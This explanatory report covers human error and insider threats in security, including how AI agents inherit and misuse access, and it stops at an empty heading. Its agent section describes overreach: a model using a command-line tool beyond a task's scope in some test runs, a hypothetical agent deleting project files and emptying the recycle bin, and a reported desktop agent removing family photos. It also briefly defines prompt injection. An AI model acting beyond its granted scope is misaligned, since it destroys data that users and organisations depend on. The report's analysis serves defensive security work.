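# Human error as a security risk in AI-assisted and agentic systems

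## What counts as human error, and what is an insider threat?

Human error, in computer security, is an action or omission that departs from what the person intended or what the situation required, without intent to harm. Examples include an administrator leaving a database open to the internet, a clerk emailing a payroll file to the wrong address, and a manager approving a request without reading it. Security specialists often treat such errors as part of the insider threat, the risk of harm from people with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, which also includes deliberate theft and sabotage. Both ideas are older than AI, but they matter more now because of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a command line, email or a database. An agent usually works with access that a person gave it, so that person's mistake can spread as far as the agent's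 access extends and as fast as the agent can act.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Much of the vocabulary for human error comes from the psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in medicine, aviation and nuclear power. He distinguished errors in which people fail to do what they planned from errors in which they follow their plan but the plan was wrong.

Slips and lapses are failures to carry out a plan. Reason tied slips to attention and lapses to memory, as *What do family physicians consider an error?* recounts in a review of medical definitions. An employee who picks the wrong "Chris" from an address list and sends a contract to a stranger has made a slip. A technician who means to close a departing contractor's account but forgets has had a lapse. A mistake, in Reason's narrower sense, is a wrong plan, such as making a folder public in the belief that only colleagues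 will find the link. A violation is a deliberate breach of a rule, such as sharing the administrator password so that a weekend repair can go ahead.

HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, separates violations from errors because violations are intentional, but adds that they are usually well-meant and rarely malicious. Under the broader definition given above, the engineer's shortcut still counts as human error, and sabotage does not. The remedies also differ by type. HSE says training helps prevent mistakes but cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which happen to experienced people doing familiar work. Better design can make slips and lapses rarer and less harmful. Violations are a reason to review the rule, which may be unworkable. HSE acknowledges that a single act can be hard to classify.

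A separate distinction concerns time. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, contrasted active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with a system, with latent conditions, weaknesses that designers, procedure writers and managers build in and that may lie dormant for years. An employee who types a password into a fake login page commits an active error, and the damage can start at once. Suppose that two years earlier somebody gave the same employee administrator rights for a week's project, and nobody took them away. That is a latent error, a mistake in set-up or design that does no harm until something later triggers it. The stolen password now opens far more than it should. (Reason's "latent conditions" is slightly wider, since he allows that the decisions behind them need not have been mistaken.)

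Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because an accident happens only when holes in many slices line up. He argued that although the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee, people can find and repair latent conditions before they contribute to an accident.

### Malicious, negligent and deceived insiders

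The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes contractors, vendors, repair staff and people who have left the organisation. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider threat as the potential for an insider to use that access or knowledge to harm the organisation, wittingly or not.

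Practitioners commonly sort insiders into three kinds. A malicious insider intends harm, for gain or out of grievance. A negligent insider is careless but intends no harm. A deceived or compromised insider is used by an outsider, who either tricks them into helping or steals their credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of identity) and acts in their name. Morey Haber of the security vendor BeyondTrust uses this split in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

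Other organisations define these categories differently, mainly in how they classify people who were deceived. CISA divides unintentional threats into negligence, where a person knows the policy and ignores it, and accident, which includes both mistyping an email address and opening an infected attachment in a phishing email. INSA's *Categories of Insider Threats* also lists phishing among unintentional threats. *What Is Your Definition of Insider Threat*, from the training organisation SANS, treats "victim" as a separate category from negligence and error. Two surveys of "unintentional insiders" may therefore be counting different people.

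When data leaks, it can be hard to tell whether the cause was a mistake, a malicious insider or an outside criminal. Suppose a firm's customer list turns up at a competitor. A salesperson may have sent it there ahead of a new job, or she may have chosen the wrong name in the address field. Or a criminal may have phished her password, downloaded the list from her account and sold it. The logs would look much alike in each case: a valid account opened a file it was authorized to open, and the file left the firm. An unfamiliar device or location may reveal the criminal, but it doesn't help distinguish malice from a mistake by the salesperson. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-software firm SailPoint, told SecureWorld that with legitimate credentials in use it is "incredibly difficult to decipher" whether malice, a mistake or a compromised account lies behind an action. Yet the response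 depends on the cause. SANS argues that malicious insiders call for investigators with a hunter's mindset, perhaps in a separate team, while careless and deceived staff need simpler security and some help.

Booth would also count AI agents as insiders. CISA's own guidance has not gone that far. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the agency revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, and the new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people. Booth's usage is reasonable in that an agent does hold legitimate access, but it leaves out the person who supplied that access and set the task. It is clearer to keep "insider" for people and to ask whose access an agent is using.

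### How an agent acts, and with whose access

If an AI system that only gives advice recommends the wrong command, a person still has to copy and run it, and may notice the error first. An agent runs the command itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) similarly distinguishes agents, which carry out actions towards a goal over time, from earlier systems, which only gave advice or outputs. It notes that people set the agents' goals, constraints and permissions.

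The same model can assist a user at each step or lead the work itself, depending on how someone sets it up. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and AI systems. All 12 occurred both when the user took part in each step and when the system led the work. The form of the failure changed with autonomy, and people had fewer chances to see what was happening, stop it or undo it. The incidents come from public repositories, so their numbers cannot be used to estimate how common each breakdown is in daily use.

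*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes how an agent usually works. The agent receives an instruction, perhaps with files or messages attached. A language model decides what to do next and selects a tool, such as a program that lists files, sends email or runs commands. The surrounding software runs the tool. In most agents, the result then goes back to the model, which selects another step, and this repeats until the task is finished.

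What an agent can do depends on its access, which it can get in several ways. On a person's own computer, it commonly runs under their account and can open whatever they can. A person can connect it to an online service such as email or file storage, which then issues a token, a digital key that works without the password. An employer can also host the agent and give it company-wide credentials. Goel points out that a user may then obtain material through the agent that they have no right to open directly.

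Agents get some of this access without anyone choosing to grant it. Goel calls this ambient authority, meaning the keys and permissions already present where the agent works. Every command the agent starts inherits them. For example, a programmer may keep the password to a production system (the live system that customers or staff depend on) in the settings of a work session. An agent started in that session can also use the password, even for a task unrelated to the production system.

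Goel describes an agent as four components, A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which they run and P the privileges available. Security risk arises when P exceeds the minimum that the task requires, because the excess privileges increase the range of systems, data and people that one mistake can affect. Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access its task needs, which removes the excess.

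In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a general command-line tool and a task that required only reading and writing files. The agent went beyond the task's scope by using the command line in four of ten runs. This shows that an agent can use access it does not need even when no attacker is involved, though a purpose-built test of one model is weak evidence about agents in general.

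### Five points where a mistake can enter

In a hypothetical case, Dana, the office manager at a small architecture firm, wants an agent to "clean up old files" on the shared drive.

Dana is in a hurry when she sets up the agent, so she gives it access to the whole drive instead of choosing folders. It gets that access through her own account, which can delete files in every project folder. The error is latent because it has not yet caused any harm. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey and interview study of software practitioners, 61.7% of survey respondents said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never grant root access, which is full control of a machine. Only 23.4% said the same of deletion, the permission that matters most in Dana's case. The respondents were also considering permissions by name, whereas Dana never saw the word "delete"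 because the permission came with her account.

The instruction is the next weak point. "Old" might mean unchanged for two years or belonging to a finished project, and "clean up" might mean archive, sort or delete. A human assistant would probably ask which was meant, but an agent may not. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes such systems as working towards outcomes "even when objectives are loosely defined". Dana's agent decides to delete whatever belongs to a finished project, but she wanted the drafts moved to an archive. In Reason's terms she has made a mistake, since she typed exactly what she planned to type. The agent's choice could also be called overreach, an action beyond what its user asked for or authorised, but with wording this loose it is hard to say where her request ended.

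To help the agent, Dana also attaches a list of finished projects, but she accidentally picks last year's version. A hospital extension on that list has since reopened in a legal dispute, and the firm must keep every drawing. Nothing in the list would alert the agent to this. The data an agent reads can also contain an attack. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a document or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Dana's drive is full of files from clients and suppliers, and she has exposed the agent to anything they wrote by giving it access to the whole drive.

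Before deleting anything, the agent shows a permission prompt, which asks a person to allow or deny one action. This prompt covers 3,412 items and names the first ten, all of which are drafts. Dana has answered such prompts all morning and clicks "Allow". Her position is ordinary. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that four relied on the user's approval at least some of the time. They also note that people tend to grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. Experiments have since measured this weakness.

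The last stage is the response to trouble. An architect cannot find the hospital drawings. Dana assumes the drive is slow to synchronise and waits. She then asks the agent to free up more space, and it empties the recycle bin. Afterwards she forgets to disconnect the agent, which is a lapse, and its weekly clean-up runs again. Four of the 12 breakdowns that Wang and colleagues identify belong to this stage: nobody notices the failure, nobody has time to intervene, an attempt to stop the agent fails, or nobody can repair the result. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that NIST, CISA and NSA listed ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for preparing for, detecting and recovering from agent incidents.

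Dana is fictional, but Wang and colleagues cite a real case of a similar task. A user asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to clean up a desktop. The user could not see which files the agent was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

### The objection to the phrase "human error"

Reason objected to blaming individuals for errors, which he called the person approach. Most people would take this approach to the lost hospital drawings and blame Dana, because she clicked "Allow". Reason wrote that blaming an individual is emotionally satisfying and suits managers and often lawyers, but it separates the act from its circumstances, which then go on to provoke the same error in other people. He cited aircraft maintenance, where about 90% of quality lapses were judged blameless. HSE similarly tells investigators to find out why a person failed and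 not to stop at "operator error".

If we apply that advice to Dana's firm, we find several other people involved. A designer made the whole drive available in one click and showed only ten of the 3,412 file names. Whoever runs the firm's computers gave an office manager the power to delete project records and kept no copy beyond the recycle bin. Goel similarly traces many of the risks of agents in general to excessive privileges and inherited authority rather than to new kinds of software flaw.

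The objection is stronger against blame than against the concept of human error. Designers' and administrators' poor choices are latent errors, so tracing the causes back reveals earlier errors by other people. Reason does not excuse everyone either, since he accepts that some unsafe acts are egregious. In real cases, the company that built an agent and the customer who used it often disagree about who is at fault. But Dana's error does not necessarily mean that the firm should focus on correcting her behavior. If it retrained her, the next office manager would still face the same set-up screen.

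## How often do mistakes lead to breaches, and does training help?

Published figures for the share of data breaches that involve human error range from 8% to 95%. Most of the difference comes from which actions count as error and which breaches are in the sample. None of the figures show how likely a particular mistake is to cause a breach, because nobody counts the misaddressed emails and careless clicks that did no harm.

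### The "human element" in Verizon's reports

The best-known figures come from the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), an annual report by the US telecommunications company Verizon. Almost a hundred organisations contribute cases, including law enforcement agencies, forensic firms and insurance brokers, according to the *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data is known to have reached an unauthorised party. The deletion of the hospital drawings by Dana's agent would not qualify, because the drawings were lost but not disclosed. Breach statistics therefore leave out data loss of this kind, which is among the easiest kinds of damage for an agent to do.

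People are involved in every breach to some degree, so Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) limits its "human element" category to breaches in which a person was a "gating factor". In these cases, the attack could not proceed until somebody in the organisation did something, such as answering a call or clicking on an email. An attack that runs automatically against flawed software does not count.

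The published share has fallen by 23 percentage points since 2021, but the definition changed twice along the way.

| Edition | Published share | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 85% | Includes malicious insiders |
| 2022 | 82% | Includes malicious insiders |
| 2023 | 74% | Includes malicious insiders |
| 2024 | 68% | Excludes malicious insiders; the old formula gives 76% |
| 2025 | 60% | Also excludes some automated extortion; the 2024 figure becomes 61% |
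| 2026 | 62% | As in 2025 |

The 2021 figure included phishing, easily guessed passwords, honest errors, bad decisions that led to malware infections, and intentional misuse of access (Spitzner, 2021, *2021 Verizon Data Breach Incident Report Insights*). Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) excluded intentional misuse because Verizon wanted the figure to show what security awareness training could affect, and such training does nothing to stop malicious insiders. A year later, Verizon corrected an error. It had classified some automated ransomware attacks as extortion, which counts as a social action.

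Verizon has published three different figures, 76%, 68% and 61%, for the breaches of November 2022 to October 2023. Changes in method account for the 15-point difference, so they could also account for most of the apparent fall since 2021.

Some of the fall is probably real, because the share dropped between the 2022 and 2023 editions, before either change, and Verizon's recalculated series also declines gradually from 2022. SANS (2023) suggested that organisations might be getting better at protecting people, or that attackers were exploiting software flaws more often. Verizon favours the second explanation. If Verizon is right, people may be making as many mistakes as before while automated attacks account for a larger share of breaches. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) treats the latest rise, from 60% to 62%, as too small to deserve much analysis, given the margin of error.

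### How much of the human element is error?

The category is much broader than honest mistakes. DomainTools (2025) reproduces the 2025 data, in which credential abuse appeared in 32% of breaches, social actions such as phishing in 23%, errors in 14%, and malware interaction, such as opening an infected attachment, in 7%. These add up to 76%, more than the 60% total, because one breach can have several components. If an employee types a password into a fake login page and a criminal then uses that password, the breach involves both a social action and credential abuse. Errors seldom overlap with the other components, according to Verizon, so they made up a little under a quarter of human-element breaches.

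Credential abuse is the largest component and the one least clearly tied to a mistake. The employee may have fallen for a phishing email, malware may have copied the password from a home computer, or another company may have lost it. Verizon's staff told SANS that phishing accounts for a huge percentage of stolen credentials, but that they often could not prove how the thief had obtained them.

Verizon classed 1,750 of the 22,624 breaches in the 2026 edition of its report as errors, meaning that somebody exposed data by accident, with no attacker needed. That is just under 8%, although one passage of the report puts the share at nearly 9%. The most common errors were misdelivery (sending data to the wrong person), misconfiguration (such as putting a database online without access controls) and loss, followed closely by publishing private data on a public server.

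The share of breaches involving errors has varied even more than the share involving the human element as a whole. According to Verizon's summary, errors accounted for 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. These percentages correspond to roughly 2,660, 1,460 and 1,750 breaches, so the number of error breaches rose between the last two editions even though their share fell.

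Changes in the sample explain much of this. For the 2024 edition, Verizon added data from several bodies to which organisations must by law report breaches, and errors became far more prominent. Verizon took this as confirmation that errors are underrepresented in media coverage and incident-response work. For 2025 it used only part of its ransomware data so that those cases would not swamp the rest. For 2026 it collected more records in bulk from ransomware and extortion campaigns, which reduced the share of every other cause. An organisation that used the 8% to decide how much to spend on preventing misdirected email would be relying partly on Verizon's choice of sources.

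SANS noted that most of these errors in the 2023 data came from system administrators and developers, who work in confusing technical environments and handle sensitive data. In the 2026 data, developers, administrators and ordinary users made the most errors. Verizon points out that there are fewer developers and administrators than ordinary users, but they tend to have wider access, so one of their mistakes can expose more.

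### What regulators record

Regulators count a different set of breaches. In Australia, businesses and federal agencies covered by the Privacy Act must notify the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) of any breach likely to cause serious harm to the people affected. The OAIC sorts the reports by cause.

Human error caused 194 of the 670 breaches notified in Australia from July to December 2025, or 29%, according to IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs* (2026). That is more than three times Verizon's share for errors. In the previous six months, the share was 36% (193 of 532), according to Bright Law's *Privacy Notifiable Data Breach dashboard*. The share fell mainly because malicious and criminal attacks rose from 308 to 405. The number of breaches from human error rose by one, so the lower percentage is not evidence that Australians had become more careful.

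The older figures don't show a steady trend either. Human error's share was 37% in OAIC statistics for July to September 2018, the scheme's first year, and 29% in the second half of 2024, according to SBS's *Australia's worst year for data breaches*. Total notifications were still rising when OAIC (2026) published new statistics in October.

Most of the Australian errors were simple, and many were slips in Reason's terms. Sparke Helmore's *OAIC's Notifiable Data Breaches statistic dashboard*, a law firm's summary of the early-2025 data, attributes 44% of the errors to personal information emailed to the wrong recipient and 22% to unintended release or publication. Another 9% happened because the sender of a group email didn't use the BCC field, which let every recipient see the others' addresses.

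New South Wales has a separate breach reporting scheme for public bodies, and IPC NSW's *MNDB Scheme Data Snapshot* (2026) found that criminal or malicious attack played a part in only 24% of breaches in the second half of 2025. Government offices send a lot of correspondence about individuals, and Verizon also finds unusually many misdelivery errors in public administration. The mix of causes is therefore likely to differ between a hospital or council and a manufacturer.

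### Where the 95% figure comes from

Vendors of security training often say that human error causes 95% of breaches. The figure goes back at least to IBM's *2014 Cyber Security Intelligence Index*, which drew on the company's work for its security clients in 2013. IBM reported that human error contributed to over 95% of the incidents it investigated.

IBM's claim differs from the popular version in two ways. IBM was describing security incidents that its analysts thought worth investigating, many of which may not have been breaches. It also counted any incident to which human error contributed, even if an attacker was mainly responsible. Its examples of human error included clicking on unsafe links, misconfiguring systems, choosing weak passwords and installing software updates late. Because late updates count, even an automated attack on an old software flaw involves human error, and few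 incidents seem to fall outside the definition.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* left out these qualifications when it stated that 95% of cybersecurity issues could be traced to human error. IBM's figure is defensible if it means that people are involved in nearly every failure of a system that people build and run. It does not show that more careful employees could have prevented 95% of breaches, though sellers of training tend to use it that way.

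### Does training reduce mistakes?

Training is the usual response to these statistics. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), for example, pairs the 62% human-element figure with security awareness and skills training. Researchers have tested training mainly against phishing, because an employer can send staff harmless fake phishing emails and record who clicks.

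One of the largest trials of phishing training took place at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to training groups or a control group and sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Employees in the training groups who clicked on a phishing link saw a page that taught them about phishing, in one of several formats, while the control group received no such training.

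The trained groups failed the tests only 1.7 percentage points less often, on average, than the control group. The researchers also found no significant relationship between having recently completed the annual security course, which all staff had to take, and avoiding the simulated attacks. The second result is weaker evidence because they did not randomise when people took the course.

The design of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. By the end of the eight months, more than half of the employees had clicked on at least one bad link, which suggests that the problem extends beyond a few careless people whom employers could find and retrain.

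The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the material. Three-quarters of visits to the training pages lasted a minute or less. Employees who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fall for later simulations, which suggests that better training might do more. But those employees chose to finish the exercise and may have been more careful to begin with.

Earlier work was more encouraging. *School of Phish* (Kumaraguru et al., 2009) tested a similar method on 515 people at Carnegie Mellon University and found that trained participants were still less likely to fall for phishing 28 days later. The benefit must have been considerably larger than in San Diego, because a 1.7-point difference would not have been detectable among so few people. However, these participants had volunteered for the study, whereas the hospital staff met the training during a working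 day, so the San Diego result is probably the better guide to what an ordinary employer can expect.

A third trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain and colleagues, 2022), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. The usual kind of training page did not make employees more resistant to phishing, and may have made them more susceptible. The trial also found that employees were good at reporting suspicious emails through a button in their mail program, and that they kept doing so for the whole 15 months.

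Verizon's 2025 data show a similar pattern. According to the passage that DomainTools quotes, about 21% of recently trained users reported simulated phishing emails, against a base rate of 5%. They were only 5% less likely to click in relative terms, which would lower a click rate of 1.4% to 1.33%. Verizon compared groups rather than running an experiment, so recently trained users may have differed in other ways. Even so, the case for training people to report attacks looks stronger than the case for training them never to click.

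All of this evidence concerns phishing, so it is of little use for judging whether a course would stop an employee from picking the wrong name in an address list. HSE's advice that training cannot eliminate slips is some reason to doubt that it would.

### What persistent errors mean for design

A small improvement can still be worthwhile. If everyone at an organisation the size of UC San Diego Health received the training, a reduction of 1.7 percentage points would mean about 330 fewer clicks per campaign, although an attacker may need only one click.

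If each of n employees independently has a probability p of clicking, the chance that at least one of them clicks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Verizon puts the median click rate in simulated email campaigns at 1.4%. At that rate, a firm with 50 employees has about an even chance of at least one click, and a firm with 500 has a 99.9% chance. If training halved the click rate, which is far more than it achieved in San Diego, the larger firm would still have a 97% chance. Real employees are not independent, since they warn one another and share habits, but any large organisation can still expect at least one click.

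Security teams also have little time to step in. In the phishing simulations that Verizon analysed for 2024, the median user who fell for an email clicked 21 seconds after opening it and entered their data 28 seconds later. A colleague who reports the same email can help the security team protect everybody else, but the first victim has probably already entered a password.

Systems therefore need to stay safe after someone makes a mistake. If logging in also requires a physical security key, a stolen password is not enough to open the account. Designers can often remove the opportunity for slips. A mailing tool can send each customer a separate message, so nobody can forget to use BCC, and a storage service can keep new databases private unless someone chooses to expose them. A mail program can hold back a file of personal data addressed to someone outside the company until the sender confirms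 the address, although this works only if the sender reads the warning. These measures are based on how the errors happen. The phishing trials did not compare them with training, so exactly how much they help is a matter of judgement.

The same reasoning applies to latent errors, which organisations are slow to correct even when someone has found them. Verizon's 2026 edition examined outside suppliers' cloud systems and found that half of the weak-password and excessive-permission problems were still open after almost eight months. Half of the problems with missing or faulty multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were fixed in about a month. Verizon's explanation is that everybody agrees on what correct multifactor authentication looks like, whereas deciding who needs which of a cloud service's many detailed permissions is close to impossible under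 normal time pressure. The 2025 edition reported a median of 94 days to deal with passwords and keys leaked in code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software.

Access that expires on a set date ends without anyone having to remember to remove it, whereas telling busy administrators to review permissions more often gives them another task they might forget. With an expiry date, the forgotten administrator rights in the earlier example would have ended with the week's project, long before anybody stole the password.

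## How have security assessments ranked insider threats over time?

Insiders topped American surveys of likely attackers in the late 1990s, until hackers overtook them in 2001. Verizon's breach counts, which began in 2008, have put outsiders ahead in every edition, although the insider share has varied between 4% and 48%. By 2022, two widely read lists of top threats, one European and one for cloud computing, no longer had a category for insiders. Some security companies have since begun calling AI agents insiders. These rankings are weak evidence about whether employees became more or less dangerous, because the assessments counted different things and kept changing how they counted.

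### The belief that most attacks come from inside

Internal threats were the main concern when companies ran isolated mainframes that few outsiders could reach, according to Verizon's *2008 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2008). That concern persisted after the mainframe era in the statistical claim that 80% of all attacks come from inside.

In *Insider Threat Myth Documentation*, Bejtlich (2009) tried to find the source of the claim that insiders cause 80% of attacks. He traced it only as far as a 2001 editorial by Eugene Schultz, a security specialist, who complained that people kept quoting "a 17-year-old FBI statistic", which would date it to about 1984. Bejtlich never found the FBI study and asked his readers to send him a copy if they had one. The editorial as printed attributed 80% of attacks to outsiders. Bejtlich first took this for a misprint, but five years later he was less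 sure.

Schultz warned against underestimating outside attacks, which were growing faster, but he still considered insiders the greatest single source of risk because their attacks did more damage. He also accepted that most successful attacks might come from inside, especially at organisations with good firewalls. Even if the 80% figure is wrong for attempted attacks, that does not show who caused most of the successful ones or most of the losses.

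### What the CSI/FBI surveys measured

The most quoted figures of the period came from an annual survey by the Computer Security Institute (CSI), an American organisation for security professionals, and the FBI's computer crime squad in San Francisco. Security staff named the groups they considered likely sources of attack. The Computer Security Institute's *CSI/FBI 2000 Computer Crime and Security Survey* (2000) shows disgruntled employees in first place every year from 1997 to 2000, named by 87%, 89%, 86% and 81% of respondents. Independent hackers came second, named by between 72% and 77%. In 2001 the order reversed, with hackers at 81% and disgruntled or dishonest insiders at 76%.

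Respondents could name several groups, so these percentages measure how many people suspected each group, not how many attacks it carried out. The question also covered only hostile employees, so the ranking left out mistakes such as an administrator accidentally leaving a server open.

Answers to other questions in the same survey suggested earlier that outsiders were the greater threat. In 1999, 57% of respondents cited their internet connection as a frequent point of attack, and 51% cited internal systems. By 2003, as Bejtlich notes, the figures were 78% and 30%. In five years of data, insiders alone never accounted for more than 7% of website intrusions.

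Some survey categories still gave a large figure for insiders. CU Times' *types of attacks* (2001) reproduces that year's list of problems detected by respondents. "Insider abuse of Net access" came second at 91%, behind viruses at 94%. Bejtlich takes this category to mean inappropriate use of the internet, which would include an employee shopping online at work. Unauthorised access by insiders, which is closer to what most people mean by an insider attack, was at 49%, down from 71% the year before.

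The survey's loss figures also left the insiders' share of the damage unclear. In 2003, respondents reported losing more than $70 million to theft of proprietary information but only $406,000 to unauthorised insider access. Insiders may have committed much of the theft, but the survey did not establish who was responsible.

The sample was also weak. Only 15% of recipients returned the 2000 questionnaire, and 8.6% returned the 1996 one. Among those who answered the relevant questions in 2000, 37% did not know how many incidents had come from inside and 42% did not know how many had come from outside. Network Computing's *Survey* quotes Rich Mogull of the research firm Gartner, who advised treating a later edition with "extreme skepticism". By then, many organisations were unwilling to report incidents for fear of harming their business.

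Insiders returned to the top in 2007, when *Insiders worse than computer viruses* (Anderson, 2007) reported that they had become the biggest threat in the CSI survey. The category that had overtaken viruses was abuse of network access or email, which included trading pornography and pirated software. That is a disciplinary problem for most employers, and it is hard to compare with the theft of a customer database.

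The last surveys by the Computer Security Institute (CSI) finally separated malicious insiders from careless ones. In the *2010 / 2011 CSI Computer Crime and Security Survey*, 59.1% of respondents believed that malicious insiders had caused none of their losses from cybercrime, but only 39.5% believed this of insiders who meant no harm. More organisations were therefore losing money, or suspected that they were, through insiders' accidents and carelessness than through malice. However, CSI's *Types of Attacks Experienced* (2010) shows that only 149 respondents answered the 2010 question about types of attack. Of these, 13% reported unauthorised access by an insider and 11% reported penetration by an outsider, a difference too small to rank one above the other.

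### The first Verizon count

Verizon's first report, in 2008, relied on case files instead of opinions, covering more than 500 breaches that its investigators had handled between 2004 and 2007. They traced 73% to outsiders, 18% to insiders and 39% to business partners, with some breaches involving more than one group. Schneier (2008), in *IT Attacks*, cited a summary that said the result contradicted a "growing orthodoxy" about insiders.

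Verizon itself limited its finding to incidents in which somebody obtained data, and accepted that insiders probably caused most security incidents overall. It also warned that insiders are good at hiding what they do. Its cases came from clients who had hired forensic investigators, which a company is more likely to do after a network intrusion than after losing a laptop or misaddressing a letter. This may partly explain why errors directly caused only about 3% of these breaches, although they contributed to 62%.

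Insider breaches were rarer but much larger. The median insider breach exposed 375,000 records, compared with 30,000 for outsiders and 187,500 for partners. Verizon multiplied each group's share of breaches by its median size to get a rough measure of risk:

- outsiders: 0.73 × 30,000 = 21,900
- insiders: 0.18 × 375,000 = 67,500
- partners: 0.39 × 187,500 = 73,125

On this measure, insiders posed about three times the risk of outsiders, even though outsiders were involved in four times as many breaches. Verizon called the calculation "back of the napkin". The median doesn't reflect how large the very largest breaches are, and a stolen record may be worth a great deal or nothing. But the result supports Schultz's argument that threats can rank in the opposite order by harm than by frequency.

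### Why the insider share jumped

Two years later, the insider share had risen to 48% in Verizon's report, or 49% in the press release. Verizon had added cases from the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime. Verizon (2010) attributed the increase mainly to the larger dataset and the kinds of cases the agency handled.

The share then dropped to 17% in the 2011 edition and 4% in 2012, as large numbers of automated attacks on small businesses entered the data. It was back at 34% by the 2019 edition, when errors accounted for 21% of breaches and misuse of access for 15%.

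*2016 U.S. State of Cybercrime Highlights* (2017), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, reports on a survey with steadier methods. Respondents attributed 27% of attacks to insiders, and the rate of insider incidents had stayed fairly constant for 11 years. During that period, Verizon's figure fell from 48% to 4% in two years. Respondents can misjudge who attacked them, but a change in Verizon's caseload seems a more likely explanation for the fall than a twelvefold drop in the importance of insiders.

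The next large jump came in 2024, when the share of breaches involving inside actors rose from 20% to 35%. Verizon's *VERIS Actors* attributes this partly to better record collection and to the legally required disclosures added for that edition. Errors made up 73% of the inside-actor breaches. The share of breaches involving ordinary employees and contractors rose from 11% to 26%, mostly because they sent data to the wrong people.

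The share of breaches attributed to inside actors fell to 18% in 2025 and 12% in 2026, but the number rose by roughly a fifth between those two years. The 2025 report attributes 2,199 breaches to inside actors, and 12% of the 22,345 breaches with a known type of actor in 2026 is about 2,700. The share fell by a third that year because the added extortion cases enlarged the total.

Regional figures vary even more. Inside actors caused 29% of breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 5% in North America and 1% in the Asia-Pacific region, according to Verizon (2025). Verizon's regional head called the 29% figure an "alarming rate of employee-driven breaches". Differences in reporting probably explain much of the gap, because European law requires organisations to report many accidental disclosures to a regulator.

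The same press release said the number of insiders in the European region had fallen by 41%, which matches the fall in their share from 49% in Verizon's 2024 figures to 29%. The release also attributed the decline to faster growth in other kinds of breach, in which case the number of insider breaches may not have fallen.

### How many inside actors mean harm?

Most of the people Verizon classifies as inside actors made a mistake. In the 2025 data, errors outnumbered deliberate misuse of access by about two to one. In 2026, Verizon recorded 766 breaches from misuse, fewer than half as many as from errors. Misuse made up just under 4% of all breaches, down from a peak of nearly 8% in the 2024 report. Verizon attributes some of the fall to changes in its data contributors and in their ability to detect malicious insiders.

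Convenience was the motive in 60% of the misuse breaches in the 2026 report, financial gain in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each. An employee who copies client files to a personal account to finish a report at home, for example, commits a violation in HSE's sense but means no harm. If the recorded motives are typical of all misuse breaches, insiders who intended harm or personal gain caused between 1% and 2% of all breaches in the report.

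The true figure could be higher than 1% to 2%. An employee who takes a customer list to a new job may never be caught, whereas a ransomware gang publishes its victims' names to put pressure on them. Verizon also stresses that a malicious employee can do as much damage as an outside attacker, or more, particularly with privileged access. The percentage is a poor guide to how much an organisation could lose, but it does suggest that an employer who thinks of insider threats mainly as spies and thieves will overlook most of the insiders in the statistics.

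### Manning, Snowden and US government priorities

The US government made insider threats a higher priority because of two very damaging leaks, although breach counts at the time gave it little reason to. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, passed hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to the website WikiLeaks. President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which required agencies that operate or access classified computer networks to set up programmes to detect and prevent insider threats. It also created a National Insider Threat Task Force to help them.

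In November 2012, the White House issued minimum standards for insider-threat programmes, covering training, monitoring of staff activity on classified networks, and the sharing of relevant information between security, personnel and counterintelligence offices. Insiders accounted for 4% of the breaches Verizon counted that year, the lowest share in its history. That figure is compatible with the White House's concern because Verizon was counting breaches at all kinds of organisation, while the White House was trying to prevent a rare event that could do exceptional harm.

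The standards did not stop Edward Snowden, a contract system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), from giving journalists a large collection of the agency's documents in 2013. Afterwards the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced that the agency would cut its system administrators by about 90% and automate much of their work. He also described a rule requiring two people for certain sensitive operations. In 2016 the Defense Department extended the requirement for insider threat programmes to contractors that hold classified information.

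Both leaks were deliberate, and the government's measures focused on people who might betray a trust. Its formal definition of an insider threat also covered insiders who did harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Some of the measures would also limit the damage from accidents, because if fewer accounts have unrestricted access, fewer people can expose or destroy everything by typing the wrong command. Automation reduces the number of people with such access, but the program that replaces an administrator also needs access, and somebody has to configure it correctly.

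### Did error push insiders off the lists?

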